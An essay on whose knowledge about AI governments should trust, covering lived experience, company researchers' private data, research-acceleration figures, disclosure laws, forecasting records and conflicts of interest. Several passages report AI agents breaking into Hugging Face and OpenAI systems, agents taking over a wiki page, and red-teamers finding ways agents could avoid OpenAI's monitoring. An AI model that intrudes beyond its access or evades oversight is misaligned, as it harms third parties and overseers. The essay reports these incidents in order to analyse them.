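If AI researchers' worries resemble the public's, governments have good reason to consult the public too. Some scholars go further and argue that people who live with a technology's effects are experts by experience. Their best-known precedent is *Misunderstood Misunderstanding*, Brian Wynne's 1992 study of Cumbrian sheep farmers.

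After the Chernobyl fallout in 1986, the British government stopped farmers in parts of Cumbria from selling their sheep and expected the ban to last three weeks. Scientists had based their prediction on clay soils, which bind radioactive caesium. The caesium stayed available to plants in the acid, peaty soil of the hills, and sheep kept eating it. Some restrictions in Britain lasted until 2012. Scientists also tried spreading a clay mineral on the ground to absorb the caesium, and kept sheep in fenced plots to measure the effect. The farmers warned that hill sheep would lose condition if penned in, and the scientists later abandoned the experiment for that reason.

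Nobody could have learned this in a laboratory. Similarly, a nurse may know that colleagues ignore an AI system's alerts at the end of a shift, and a benefits claimant may know that an appeal form is impossible to complete on a phone. Developers who never ask such people will design their tests around conditions that do not exist in practice.

But the farmers could not tell from experience where the contamination came from. Many suspected the nearby Sellafield nuclear plant, while officials insisted on Chernobyl. Radiation scientists had to measure the proportions of different forms of caesium to find out, and they later attributed only about half of the caesium to Chernobyl. The rest came from older sources, including weapons tests and a 1957 fire at Sellafield, so the farmers were right to distrust the official account.

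First-hand knowledge of harm from AI has the same limit. Black patients whom the hospital algorithm passed over could have described being ill without extra help, but they could not have known that the cause was the algorithm's use of cost as a measure of need. Experience is not enough to choose a remedy either. A man arrested after a false face match knows better than anyone how the mistake harmed him, but officials choosing a remedy also need to know how each option would affect other suspects and victims of crime.

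Experience helps least with harms that have not happened yet. Nobody has lived through the loss of control of a superintelligent AI, so neither a farmer nor an engineer can judge from experience how likely it is. People who would bear a risk still have a claim to help decide whether to accept it, even without expertise, and everyone would bear the risk of extinction.

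## What do company researchers know that outsiders cannot?

Company researchers have spent months working with models that nobody else has seen. That experience is their best answer to all three rival groups. Academics weigh evidence after someone publishes it, open-weight researchers study models some months behind the frontier, and ethics scholars seldom see what users and chatbots write to each other. When a government asks what the next frontier model will be able to do, the people training it can test it.

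Frontier developers can also use a new model in their own research before they sell it, as The Rundown AI points out. If AI is speeding up AI research, the first signs will therefore appear inside the companies. The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* may have had good evidence and not been free to publish it, but readers outside the companies cannot check whether that evidence exists.

### Secrets, skills and access

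Some of what the companies know is **secret**, such as the mixture of texts in a model's training data, which they could disclose but choose not to. Some is **tacit**, meaning know-how that people gain by practice and find hard to write down. Other facts **depend on access**, because nobody can learn them without examining a particular model or set of records. A law can make a company disclose its secrets, but outsiders would still need practice to gain the tacit know-how, and even a very skilled researcher cannot test a model that its developer does not share.

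| What the companies hold | Main kind | What would open it to others |
|---|---|---|
| Unreleased models | Dependent on access | Permission to test them |
| Training data and methods | Secret | Disclosure, or a rival who works out a similar method |
| Failed experiments | Secret, though staff remember many of them | Publication of negative results, or hiring the staff |
| Usage logs | Dependent on access | Research agreements, or users who donate their conversations |
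| Incident records | Secret | A legal duty to report |
| Experience of large training runs | Tacit | Working on such a run, or hiring people who have |

Failed experiments are easy to undervalue. Scientists mostly publish what worked, so an outsider who has read every paper still doesn't know which promising ideas failed. Suppose there are 20 plausible ways to improve a training method, only one works, and each costs $1 million to test at full scale. A company that tests them in random order will spend $10.5 million on average to find the one that works. A rival that already knows ten of the failures will spend $5.5 million on average.

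Experience with large training runs is harder to pass on. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta's training of its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs stopped 466 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. Faulty hardware caused most of the unplanned stops. Anyone can read those figures, but an engineer learns to tell a failing chip from a mistake in the code by dealing with many such stops. Similarly, in a 1974 study of laboratories trying to copy a new type of laser, Harry Collins found that none of the scientists he spoke to had managed it from written descriptions alone.

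Usage logs are different again, because people outside the companies already know how to analyse them. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) compared how OpenAI's staff and its customers used Codex, the company's programming agent. The number of active users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. The share of individual users who gave Codex at least one task that would take an experienced person over eight hours rose nearly tenfold. Two of the six authors were professors, from Columbia Business School and the Wharton School, who already had the skills to study the logs but had to work for OpenAI as paid contractors to get access to them.

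### How far AI speeds up the companies' research

The speed of research inside the companies matters a great deal for policy, but most of the direct evidence is private. Several developers published some of this evidence in 2026.

The most detailed account is OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), dated 6 September. The company announced that it had met its goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. By mid-August its research staff were using 3.1 "agent-workdays" for every workday of human labour, where

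agent-workdays per human workday = (total hours that agents ran ÷ 8) ÷ workdays of human labour.

The number is less dramatic than it sounds because agents can run side by side. A researcher who keeps four agents running for a little over six hours has used 3.1 agent-workdays, even if they throw away everything three of the agents produced. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* also notes that the ratio measures running time and does not establish a threefold gain in productivity. OpenAI also counted everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including people who manage projects or maintain infrastructure.

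Other figures in the account show more clearly how the work has changed. The median researcher, ranked by use of agents, used more than $600 of computing a day at customer prices, and one in ten used more than $7,000. Staff asked for technical help less often on a main internal channel, and one team stopped holding its advice sessions. But agents did very little high-level planning, and more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but the company also had much more computing power than before, so agents may not have been the main cause. OpenAI expected overall progress to be slower than these measures suggest.

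A follow-up in November, also titled *Research acceleration*, included sections on researchers' own views of AI and on how capable OpenAI's models had become. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported that agents now finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. The agents did well at monitoring training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the part of the system that runs a finished model.

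Anthropic had released figures of its own in June. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, its engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter, on average, as they did from 2021 to 2025. A large increase in code can produce a much smaller increase in the speed of research, because the other parts of a project take as long as before:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − s + s ÷ k),

where s is the share of a project's time that people used to spend on coding and k is how many times faster the coding has become. If coding took 40% of the time and is now eight times faster, the whole project goes only about 1.5 times as fast. Some of the extra code may also be worth less than the code people used to write by hand.

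Google DeepMind looked at results rather than activity and reached a different conclusion, published in October with Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, AI wrote most of the company's production code, but the company saw no significant speed-up in its AI progress. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above that trend, which Google attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

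These results are more compatible than they seem, because AI could write most of a company's code without changing the trend in capability if researchers were mainly waiting for chips. But on 29 November, The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reported that the laboratory's head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, considered recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent progress and faster releases. He meant AI systems helping scientists to design, train and debug their successors. Things may have changed since October, or he may have been using a looser standard than the people who compiled the figures. Either way, people at one company with access to the same internal data gave different public answers.

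Outsiders have approached the question by testing models that anyone can use. In July, METR (2026) acknowledged many credible claims of acceleration but thought it hard to tell how large the effect was. It studied a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, in which each further 1% improvement cost very roughly $2,500 of human labour. In preliminary runs that cost more than $10,000, AI agents matched at most about $3,000 of human effort.

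Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked recent frontier models to invent a training technique as good as a newly published one they had never seen. In the published technique, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The best attempt achieved 15% of the published technique's gain, although the models used thousands of dollars' worth of GPU time. This was an early test against a single technique, so the models might do better against another.

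By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, had concluded from METR's tests of public models that the abilities useful for AI research were rising fast and becoming harder to measure. Such tests are a good check on broad claims about what AI can do, but they cannot show how much faster a particular company is working, which also depends on its chips, its staff and models it has not released.

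### What developers choose to disclose

The companies decided which of those figures to publish. Researchers at Stanford and several other universities measure how much developers disclose overall in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores each developer on 100 items worth one point each. In the latest edition, from December 2025, 13 companies averaged about 40 points. The average a year earlier was 58, but the researchers had since changed the items and added companies, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14 each.

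The index's entries on individual companies show what they withhold. Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report* gave Google no points for explaining how it pays for licensed data or for naming its main sources of new human-made data. Google said it was withholding the sources for safety and security reasons. That may be a real concern, since detailed knowledge of training data could help someone tamper with it. The same details would also help competitors, and outsiders cannot tell which reason mattered more.

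IBM's score shows that a commercial developer can disclose nearly everything on the list. IBM risks less by doing so, because its models are not at the frontier and few rivals would gain much by copying them. A high score doesn't mean that a company understands its models well, since the index gives credit for publishing information, not for discovering it.

### Who knew what in the July 2026 break-in

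The break-in at Hugging Face is a good case for checking the companies' claim, because it involved an unreleased model and incident records. As the victim, Hugging Face noticed the break-in days before OpenAI traced it to its own test.

OpenAI then quickly learned more. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had also compromised its own research infrastructure, it shut down the service where they trained, and later restored it with tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Outsiders could not have discovered most of this. In September, OpenAI published an unusually full account of how the restrictions had affected its research.

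One detail in that account matters for any policy of slowing AI down. On 7 August, OpenAI found signs that its forthcoming model, Astra, might have critical cyberattack abilities, and imposed further security restrictions on it. In the following week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, but use by other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall. These figures imply that the total dropped by only around 2%. Only someone with records of how the chips were used could see that most of that computing power had moved to other models. An outsider who heard about the restrictions might have assumed that the company was training less.

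OpenAI had been less open about another incident. In early September, Fortune (2026) reported new evidence that a different group of OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki page, and that the company had failed to disclose it. People outside OpenAI could see the damage to the wiki, just as Hugging Face could see the intrusion into its own systems. Only the developer can trace such an incident back through the model's training, but it is not always the first to know about it.

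### Staff who leave and rivals who catch up

A company's knowledge spreads as its staff change jobs. California, where most frontier developers are based, does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. People who move take with them their skills and their memory of what failed. Researchers who left OpenAI in 2020 and 2021 founded Anthropic, which released its first Claude models to the public in 2023.

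These moves mainly benefit the next employer. Former staff can publicly describe a company's culture and their own fears in general terms, as Coxon did, but confidentiality agreements usually stop them from publishing internal results. Until 2024, OpenAI also had agreements under which departing employees could lose shares if they criticised the company. It released most former employees from these agreements after the news site Vox reported on them.

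Rivals can uncover some of a company's secrets without hiring its researchers. In September 2024, OpenAI introduced o1, a model that worked through a problem at length before answering. The company published little about how it had trained o1 and hid the model's full reasoning from users. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of R1, which did about as well as o1 on tests of mathematics and programming, and described how it had trained the model. For much of the training, DeepSeek gave R1 problems whose answers a computer could check and rewarded it for correct answers. Unusually, DeepSeek also described two approaches that had not worked.

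The general idea behind one of the most important advances in recent AI therefore remained exclusive for only about four months. DeepSeek's success did not reveal whether OpenAI had used the same method, and DeepSeek kept its own training data secret, but outsiders could now study such a model closely. Rivals cannot reproduce usage logs or incident records in this way, because they are records of particular events. These records may be the companies' most durable advantage, and they come from having customers as much as from having good scientists.

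### Evaluators with special access

Companies let some outsiders examine their internal systems. In 2026 two researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI used to monitor its internal agents. METR published the results in October as *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*. The researchers found several ways an agent could avoid monitoring, and found that OpenAI was not monitoring any reinforcement learning runs when their work began. OpenAI wrote in *How we detect frontier model misalignment*, also in October, that it now monitors every such run for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

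Two people with deep access found serious gaps in OpenAI's oversight of its own models in three weeks. However, their findings describe the system as it stood on 21 July, and they could examine it only because OpenAI let them. A company can choose which evaluators to invite, how long they stay and which systems they see. Evaluators who depend on being invited back may also hesitate to publish harsh findings, although METR's willingness to publish these suggests that it does not.

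Google also chooses who gets early access. *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026) reported on 1 October that the new model would go first to a select group of cybersecurity specialists. They could use it without the usual safeguards, which makes sense because their job is to find flaws before attackers do. Almost two weeks later, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) explained Google's approach to the model's safety for the public. Google's full report has sections on tests by independent outsiders, including tests of whether the model could help someone make biological or chemical weapons. Until other researchers could use the model themselves, they had to rely on what Google and these testers reported.

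Governments can ask for more, but they do not always share what they learn. A US executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary arrangement that would let the government examine the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the arrangement. Officials may now know more than academics about a new model, while the public knows no more than before. Testing before release also misses models that a company never intends to release, such as the prototype in the July break-in.

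### Duties to disclose

State laws have begun to require AI companies to disclose information that they could previously choose to withhold. The Paypers summarised the New York and California rules in *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and the law firm Morrison Foerster described the Illinois law in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

| Law | Takes effect | Main duties of large frontier developers |
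|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish safety frameworks, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish safety frameworks, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027, with audits from 2028 | Similar duties, and an independent audit every year |

New York's law applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and the fine for a first violation can reach $1 million. That is small for companies of this size, so they may care more about the embarrassment of a violation than the fine.

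Outsiders can learn from a published safety framework which dangers a company has promised to test for and what it will do if it finds them, but not how the tests went. Incident reports give officials facts they would otherwise have to get from journalists or victims, but the public may see little of these reports. California's reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the public records law does not cover them.

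What companies must report also depends on what counts as an incident. Under SB 53, losing control of a model is a critical safety incident if it causes death or injury. An incident can also qualify if a model deceives its developer's monitoring in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A break-in like the one in July, in which nobody was hurt, might therefore not have to be reported, even though people learned more from it about how frontier models behave than from most published tests.

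The Illinois audits could go furthest, because an auditor can compare a company's promises with its internal records. But showing that a company kept its promises doesn't show that they were adequate. Judging that takes people who understand the models, many of whom work for the companies the law covers or have recently left them. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires companies to publish their training methods or users' conversations. Whistleblower protection may partly fill the gap, since employees can report dangers that no form covers, but only if someone on the staff has noticed the danger and is willing to report it.

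### Permission and understanding

Much of what company researchers know depends on the access their employers give them as well as their own ability. An engineer who resigns from a frontier developer keeps their skills but immediately loses access to its unreleased models. An academic who joins the same company gains that access on the first day, before learning anything new about training models. Once the two professors who studied OpenAI's logs had signed their contracts, they could answer questions that their colleagues could not, although their skill as economists had not changed.

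A person who has tested an unreleased model knows things about it that a better scientist without access does not, and a government should ask that person. But where two experts differ mainly in who has permission to test the model, the government can often require access for more people instead of treating those who already have it as the only authorities. Tacit knowledge of training is the exception, because outsiders would need years and a very large budget to acquire it. Governments need that knowledge to build a frontier model, but they need it much less to find out whether a company left its agents unmonitored.

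Anthropic's researchers can inspect every weight and activation of Claude, but much about how it works remains unexplained. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey wrote that a full account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult to obtain, so the team was shifting from trying to explain neural networks completely to safety work that could produce results within 18 months. The team had made better progress with tools that translate a model's internal activity into ordinary text. Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools in its products, but the team does not consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

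## Whose judgements have proved accurate, and whose interests colour them?

Anyone can apply two of Goldman's tests, track records and interests, without access to a model or training in computer science. They can compare a dated forecast with what happened, or look up who pays the forecaster. By late 2026, enough forecasts about AI could be checked to compare the accuracy of company leaders, other experts, skilled forecasters and the public. Most of these forecasts were about what AI can do and how much money it earns, so they are a poor test of expertise about harm.

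### Eighteen months of forecasts

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts from roughly the previous 18 months with events up to October 2026. Todd co-founded 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice and encourages people to work on risks from AI. He found that the general public and superforecasters, who have outstanding records in contests to predict world events, had underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts came closer but still underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and as a rule of thumb, what they expected within six months took six to 18 months.

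| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Longest tasks, in human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
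| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, well above the average forecast) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| When AI will solve a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |

Most forecasters did expect, correctly, that AI would have no large effect on economic growth or employment by now.

Todd assessed his own forecasts. In March 2025 he had argued for a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030, so a finding that AI moved faster than expected supports his main position even where it counts against his numbers. Some of those numbers were informal guesses about where a trend would lead if it continued. Of his five formal forecasts, three fell within the range he had given and two were much too slow.

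The questions also overlap. A model that gets better at programming will probably raise its test scores, the length of the tasks it can finish and its maker's revenue, so several forecasts that miss in the same direction may reflect one mistake about the underlying trend. During a period of rapid progress, anyone who always expects rapid progress will also look like a good forecaster.

His verdict on company leaders needs particular caution. AI Forecast Ledger's website *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) grades well-known public predictions. By early September it had settled five and counted only one as correct, the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Three of the four misses came from company leaders. Amodei expected AI to be writing 90% of code by 2025, Elon Musk expected it to be smarter than any human by the end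 of that year, and Altman expected AI agents to join the workforce.

The two sets of scores differ partly because the website counts a late success as a failure, while Todd's rule of thumb allows a delay of up to a year. Anthropic was producing 80% of its code with its own programming agent by 2026, so Amodei's prediction looks premature rather than foolish, at least for his own company. The website also picks the most prominent predictions, which are likely to be the boldest, and five cases are too few to rank anyone.

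### One test, five forecasts

Forecasts of scores on FrontierMath are easier to compare, because several groups answered nearly the same question. The test consists of mathematics problems that might take a doctoral student several days, with answers that a computer can check. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports a survey of 421 people, mostly early in their careers in AI. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger project, in which the Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public every month. Fifteen users of the forecasting site Metaculus answered its question *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024).

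| Forecasters | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 15 Metaculus users | 65.7% by the end of 2025 | 40.7% |
| 421 survey respondents | 40% by the end of 2025 | 40.7% |
| Todd alone | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Experts on the panel | 75% by the end of 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Public on the panel | 50% by the end of 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |

The median expert forecast was more than four years too late. Only 23% of the experts and 6% of the public expected a score of at least 90% by the end of 2030. But the 421 survey respondents were almost exactly right about 2025, and the small Metaculus group's forecast was 25 points too high, so it is too strong to say that almost everyone underestimated progress that year. The survey respondents overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified, the test of software repairs, expecting 88% when the best model reached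 80.9%.

Todd's 32% may be more accurate than it appears. The panel's FrontierMath question covered the ends of 2025, 2027 and 2030, not 2026. If he was answering for 2025, his forecast was about eight points too low instead of more than 60.

This track record depends on scores from FrontierMath. OpenAI paid for the creation of most of the benchmark's problems and has had access to most of them. That does not make the scores false, but outsiders who judge forecasters by such tests are relying partly on companies with an interest in the results.

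### Do company employees forecast differently?

If company researchers' private knowledge gives them a large advantage, their forecasts should at least differ from other people's. As a rough check on this using the expert panel, Murphy and colleagues' group comparisons are useful. They divided 339 experts into 76 computer scientists, 76 industry employees, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists, then compared every pair of groups on every question with a clear bearing on progress. Only 32 of the 408 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 20 at the threshold they used.

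On this evidence, people who work in the AI industry do not expect much faster progress than professors or economists do. Experts disagreed widely, but mostly with others in their own group. A quarter of the experts gave AI at least an 81% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, while another quarter gave it 30% or less.

The check is weaker for frontier developers. Only 20 of the 76 industry experts worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. Staff of the leading AI companies made up 18% of the people invited but 8% of those who answered, and those who did not answer may have known the most. Murphy and colleagues adjusted their totals for this and found little change, but no adjustment can recover the opinions of people who never replied. They also compared only what each group expected. Most of the panel's forecasts have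 not yet come due, so they cannot show how often each employer's staff were right.

Company chiefs predicted faster change than the panel did. Amodei said in January 2025 that AI would be broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027, while the average panellist gave a scenario of rapid progress by 2030 only a 23% chance. Events in mathematics have since moved towards the chiefs' predictions. The forecasts about jobs are still unresolved. Amodei said in May 2025 that AI could raise unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years, and the median panellist expected white-collar employment to grow by 2% by the end of 2030.

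An older contest has more settled results. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists to predict threats to humanity and related trends. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scored the first 38 questions to come due. The superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the mathematics olympiad by 2025, and the specialists 8.6%. It happened in July 2025. A common way to mark such forecasts is the Brier score,

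score = (forecast probability − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and a lower score is better. The superforecasters score 0.95 on this question and the specialists 0.84. Someone who tossed a coin and said 50% would have scored 0.25.

Across all 38 questions, however, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Specialists had also expected more progress than superforecasters in green technology, where they were less accurate. They forecast that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters forecast $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. People who work in a field may be inclined to expect a lot from it, which made the specialists' forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for hydrogen. Individual forecasters in both groups were also no more accurate than a simple rule that extended the current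 trend.

### Why a good record on capabilities says little about harm

In the same tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on settled short-run questions and their estimates of catastrophic risk by 2100. A government could not have used the accuracy scores to decide whether to believe the worried participants or the calm ones.

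The harm a model causes depends on more than its ability. Geoffrey Hinton was right to back neural networks, the design behind today's models, through decades when most AI researchers preferred other methods. But he wrongly predicted that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021, the fourth miss on AI Forecast Ledger's list. Employment in radiology depends on hospitals, regulators, demand for scans and the rest of a radiologist's work, as well as on how well a program reads scans.

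*The Epistemic Authority of Deep Learning Pioneers*, an essay about Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, argues that the three deserve credit for early predictions that came true. It adds that Hinton chose neural networks because they resemble the brain, but that this resemblance was probably not why they worked. Like nearly everyone else, the three also failed to foresee how quickly AI would advance in the years before the essay. Their shared record cannot settle the argument about extinction, because Hinton and Bengio fear it and LeCun does not.

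Forecasts of rare events are also hard to check. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1% a year and another at 0.1%. Ten years without a catastrophe would be about 90% likely if the first is right and 99% likely if the second is, so a quiet decade hardly distinguishes them. If a forecast of extinction came true, nobody would be left to check it. And if a forecast of harm persuades companies to add safeguards that prevent it, the forecaster looks wrong even though the warning was useful.

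The 2025 survey came closer to scoring forecasts of harm. Respondents estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its own official risk ratings for its models that year. The median estimates were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting on their own, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings. The average Brier score for those estimates is 0.26, no better than answering 50% every time. The largest error was on weapons, where respondents did not expect models to give much useful help to people with little training. Epoch AI notes that superforecasters and biology experts had made the same mistake in another study.

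The same people had predicted FrontierMath almost perfectly. Three questions are too few to establish how good anyone is at forecasting. OpenAI's ratings describe what a model could help someone do, so the forecasts could come true without anybody being hurt. Respondents also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technological change as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, and about 0.6% did. Three-quarters of them thought there was more than a 10% chance that AI able to do every human job would lead to something as bad as extinction. Readers can't judge whether that figure is sensible from the respondents' forecasts about mathematics and public opinion.

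Since track records say so little about harm, outsiders tend to fall back on interests when two experts disagree about it.

### Pay, shares and warnings that cost something

Senior researchers at frontier developers earn very high pay, usually with much of it in company shares, so they have a reason to want the company to grow and governments to allow that growth.

A financial interest in an AI company could bias a researcher's claims in either direction. The researcher might play down dangers to avoid regulation that would hurt the share price. Critics who call danger a selling point think the same researcher might exaggerate them. Each may be true of some people, so knowing about the interest does not help an outsider decide whether to believe reassurance or alarm.

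A better test is whether the speaker stands to lose anything by making a statement. Suppose a researcher who gains by giving a warning would give it 60% of the time if they believed it and 40% of the time if they did not. Hearing the warning then multiplies the odds that they believe it by 1.5. If they would lose their job for giving the warning, they might give it only 20% of the time if they believed it and 2% of the time if they did not, so hearing it would multiply the odds by ten.

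Jacob Coxon acted against his financial interests when he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and publicly attacked its safety practices. Someone who resigns gives up future pay and normally any unvested shares. If he kept any vested shares, his criticism could only lower their value. The theory that warnings of danger help sell AI fits his case badly, since customers are unlikely to pay more for a model because a former employee calls its maker careless.

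A well-publicised resignation also has rewards, such as attention and possible work with organisations that share the speaker's fears. These are probably small beside the pay at a frontier developer, and his conduct is good evidence that he meant what he said. Whether he was right depends on the claim. He had seen Anthropic's safety practices for himself, so his account of them deserves weight, especially since colleagues endorsed his concerns while still employed there. His experience gave him no comparable evidence about whether AI could kill everyone.

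Daniel Kokotajlo took a clearer financial risk when he left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to promise never to criticise it. He expected to lose shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth, but OpenAI later let departing staff keep their shares. He then led the writing of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI progresses extremely fast. Todd cites an estimate that events have since moved at 70–90% of the scenario's pace, which makes it one of the more accurate forecasts of the period. One of its two endings is a catastrophe, which, like other predictions of catastrophe, can't be tested yet.

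### Industry money in universities

Academics who criticise company researchers for their salaries often depend on the same companies for equipment. *Open Science, Closed Models* (Trišović and Sivaloganathan, 2026) examined how this dependence relates to the AI models scientists choose. The researchers collected 104,226 papers from 2018 to 2025 that cite well-known AI models. They used language models to identify who funded each paper and whether the scientists only mentioned a model, used it as it was, or built on it.

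Papers with only public funding were five percentage points more likely to involve an open-weight model than papers with no identified funder. Papers with only private funding, which here includes charitable foundations, showed no such difference. The most suggestive result is that papers acknowledging cloud credits, which companies give researchers to spend on the companies' own computing services, were 3.8 points less likely to involve an open-weight model. Donated hardware and time on shared supercomputers were associated with slightly more use of open-weight models. Trišović and Sivaloganathan suggest this is because a donated chip can run any model, while a credit works only on one company's platform.

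The result is fragile. Only 940 papers acknowledged credits, and their share was falling. About half of the difference disappeared once the two researchers controlled for model size, and the difference was no longer statistically significant when they looked only at papers with full information about authors' countries. Scientists who already wanted a closed model may also have applied for credits to pay for it. Above all, the study measures only which models scientists chose, so it gives no evidence that professors with free credits write more kindly about the company that gave them.

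The share of computer science papers in the sample with at least one industry author fell from 19.2% in 2018–2022 to 9.1% in 2023–2025. Trišović and Sivaloganathan suspect that companies' influence is moving from joint authorship to supplying infrastructure, which is harder for readers to see. Among papers whose authors all worked in poorer countries (excluding China), the share of active users relying on a closed model rose from 0.4% to 10%.

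Joint posts in universities and industry blur the line between the groups further, and academics who hold them seem to attract journalists. The Reuters Institute's *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?* counted news mentions, up to September 2019, of the 150 most-cited academic AI specialists in Britain and the 150 most-cited in the United States. The 49 with industry ties, 16% of the total, received 64.8% of the mentions but only 18.3% of the academic citations. Per person, they were mentioned about nine times as often as the others. A scholar's citation count had no detectable effect on how often the news mentioned them.

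The Reuters Institute gives two possible explanations. One is that companies have large publicity departments, and journalists short of time return to people who have given good quotes before. The other is that companies hire academics who are already famous. The data are too old to describe coverage today, but they show that quoting a professor never guaranteed independence, and that the press was treating people with company ties as the authorities on AI well before ChatGPT.

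### Foundations, reputations and the business of openness

Scholars of ethics and society rarely have shares to protect, but they too depend on funders. DAIR, Timnit Gebru's institute, started in 2021 with money from foundations including Ford and MacArthur. A foundation that exists to fight discrimination will probably fund a study of biased hiring software more readily than a study of whether the software improved on the managers it replaced. As with industry grants, the funding is most likely to affect which questions scholars ask.

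Some of these scholars have also suffered professionally for their opinions. Gebru lost her job at Google in December 2020 in a dispute over *Stochastic Parrots*. She says Google fired her, while Google says it accepted her resignation. Google dismissed her co-author Margaret Mitchell two months later. Their warning was sincere by the same standard that makes Coxon's credible.

Foundations also support people who study extreme risks and forecasting. Open Philanthropy, a funder long interested in AI catastrophe, helped pay for the expert panel. Its main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic. People with ties to effective altruism, the movement that provides much of this funding, made up 28% of the panel's respondents but 14% of those invited. When Murphy and colleagues reduced the weight of these respondents to match their share of invitations, the results barely changed.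 The headline finding, that most experts expected slower progress than company leaders did, did not obviously help anyone who wanted to alarm the public.

Experts can find a reputation as hard to give up as a salary. According to Todd, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was one of the few people to predict AI's coming success in mathematics in July 2025, and Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". Schmidt built a fortune in the industry and Marcus has built a public career on doubting its promises, so either would find it awkward to change sides. A critic who has said for years that language models cannot reason has a personal stake in the next result that seems to show they can.

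Open-weight researchers have the most direct stake in their cause, because a ban on open weights would end much of their work. Companies also support them. In 2025 Nvidia, whose chips run both open and closed models, promised $77 million to the Allen Institute for AI, which makes Olmo, alongside $75 million from the US National Science Foundation. The grant lets outsiders study a model together with its training data, and it also pays for models that people will run on Nvidia's chips.

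### What a conflict of interest proves

A conflict of interest should affect how much an outsider relies on someone's word, but it has no bearing on evidence that the outsider, or anyone they trust, can check directly. Although OpenAI had a great deal to gain from its proof about fluid equations, a computer can verify each step. By contrast, readers have to take the company's word for how far AI speeds up its own research, because the records stay inside the company. They should therefore consider its interests when deciding how much to believe that account.

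An interest in making a claim is also not evidence that the claim is false. If a company would call its model safe whether or not it was, its statement is no evidence either way. Critics sometimes treat such a statement as a sign that the model is dangerous. Defenders of the companies make a similar mistake when they dismiss a study because a foundation with known views paid for it.

People with an interest in the outcome also choose which questions to study, which results to publish and when to stop looking for errors, and that interest can bias each choice in the same direction. A declaration of interests is therefore more useful when it comes with the data and any unpublished results.

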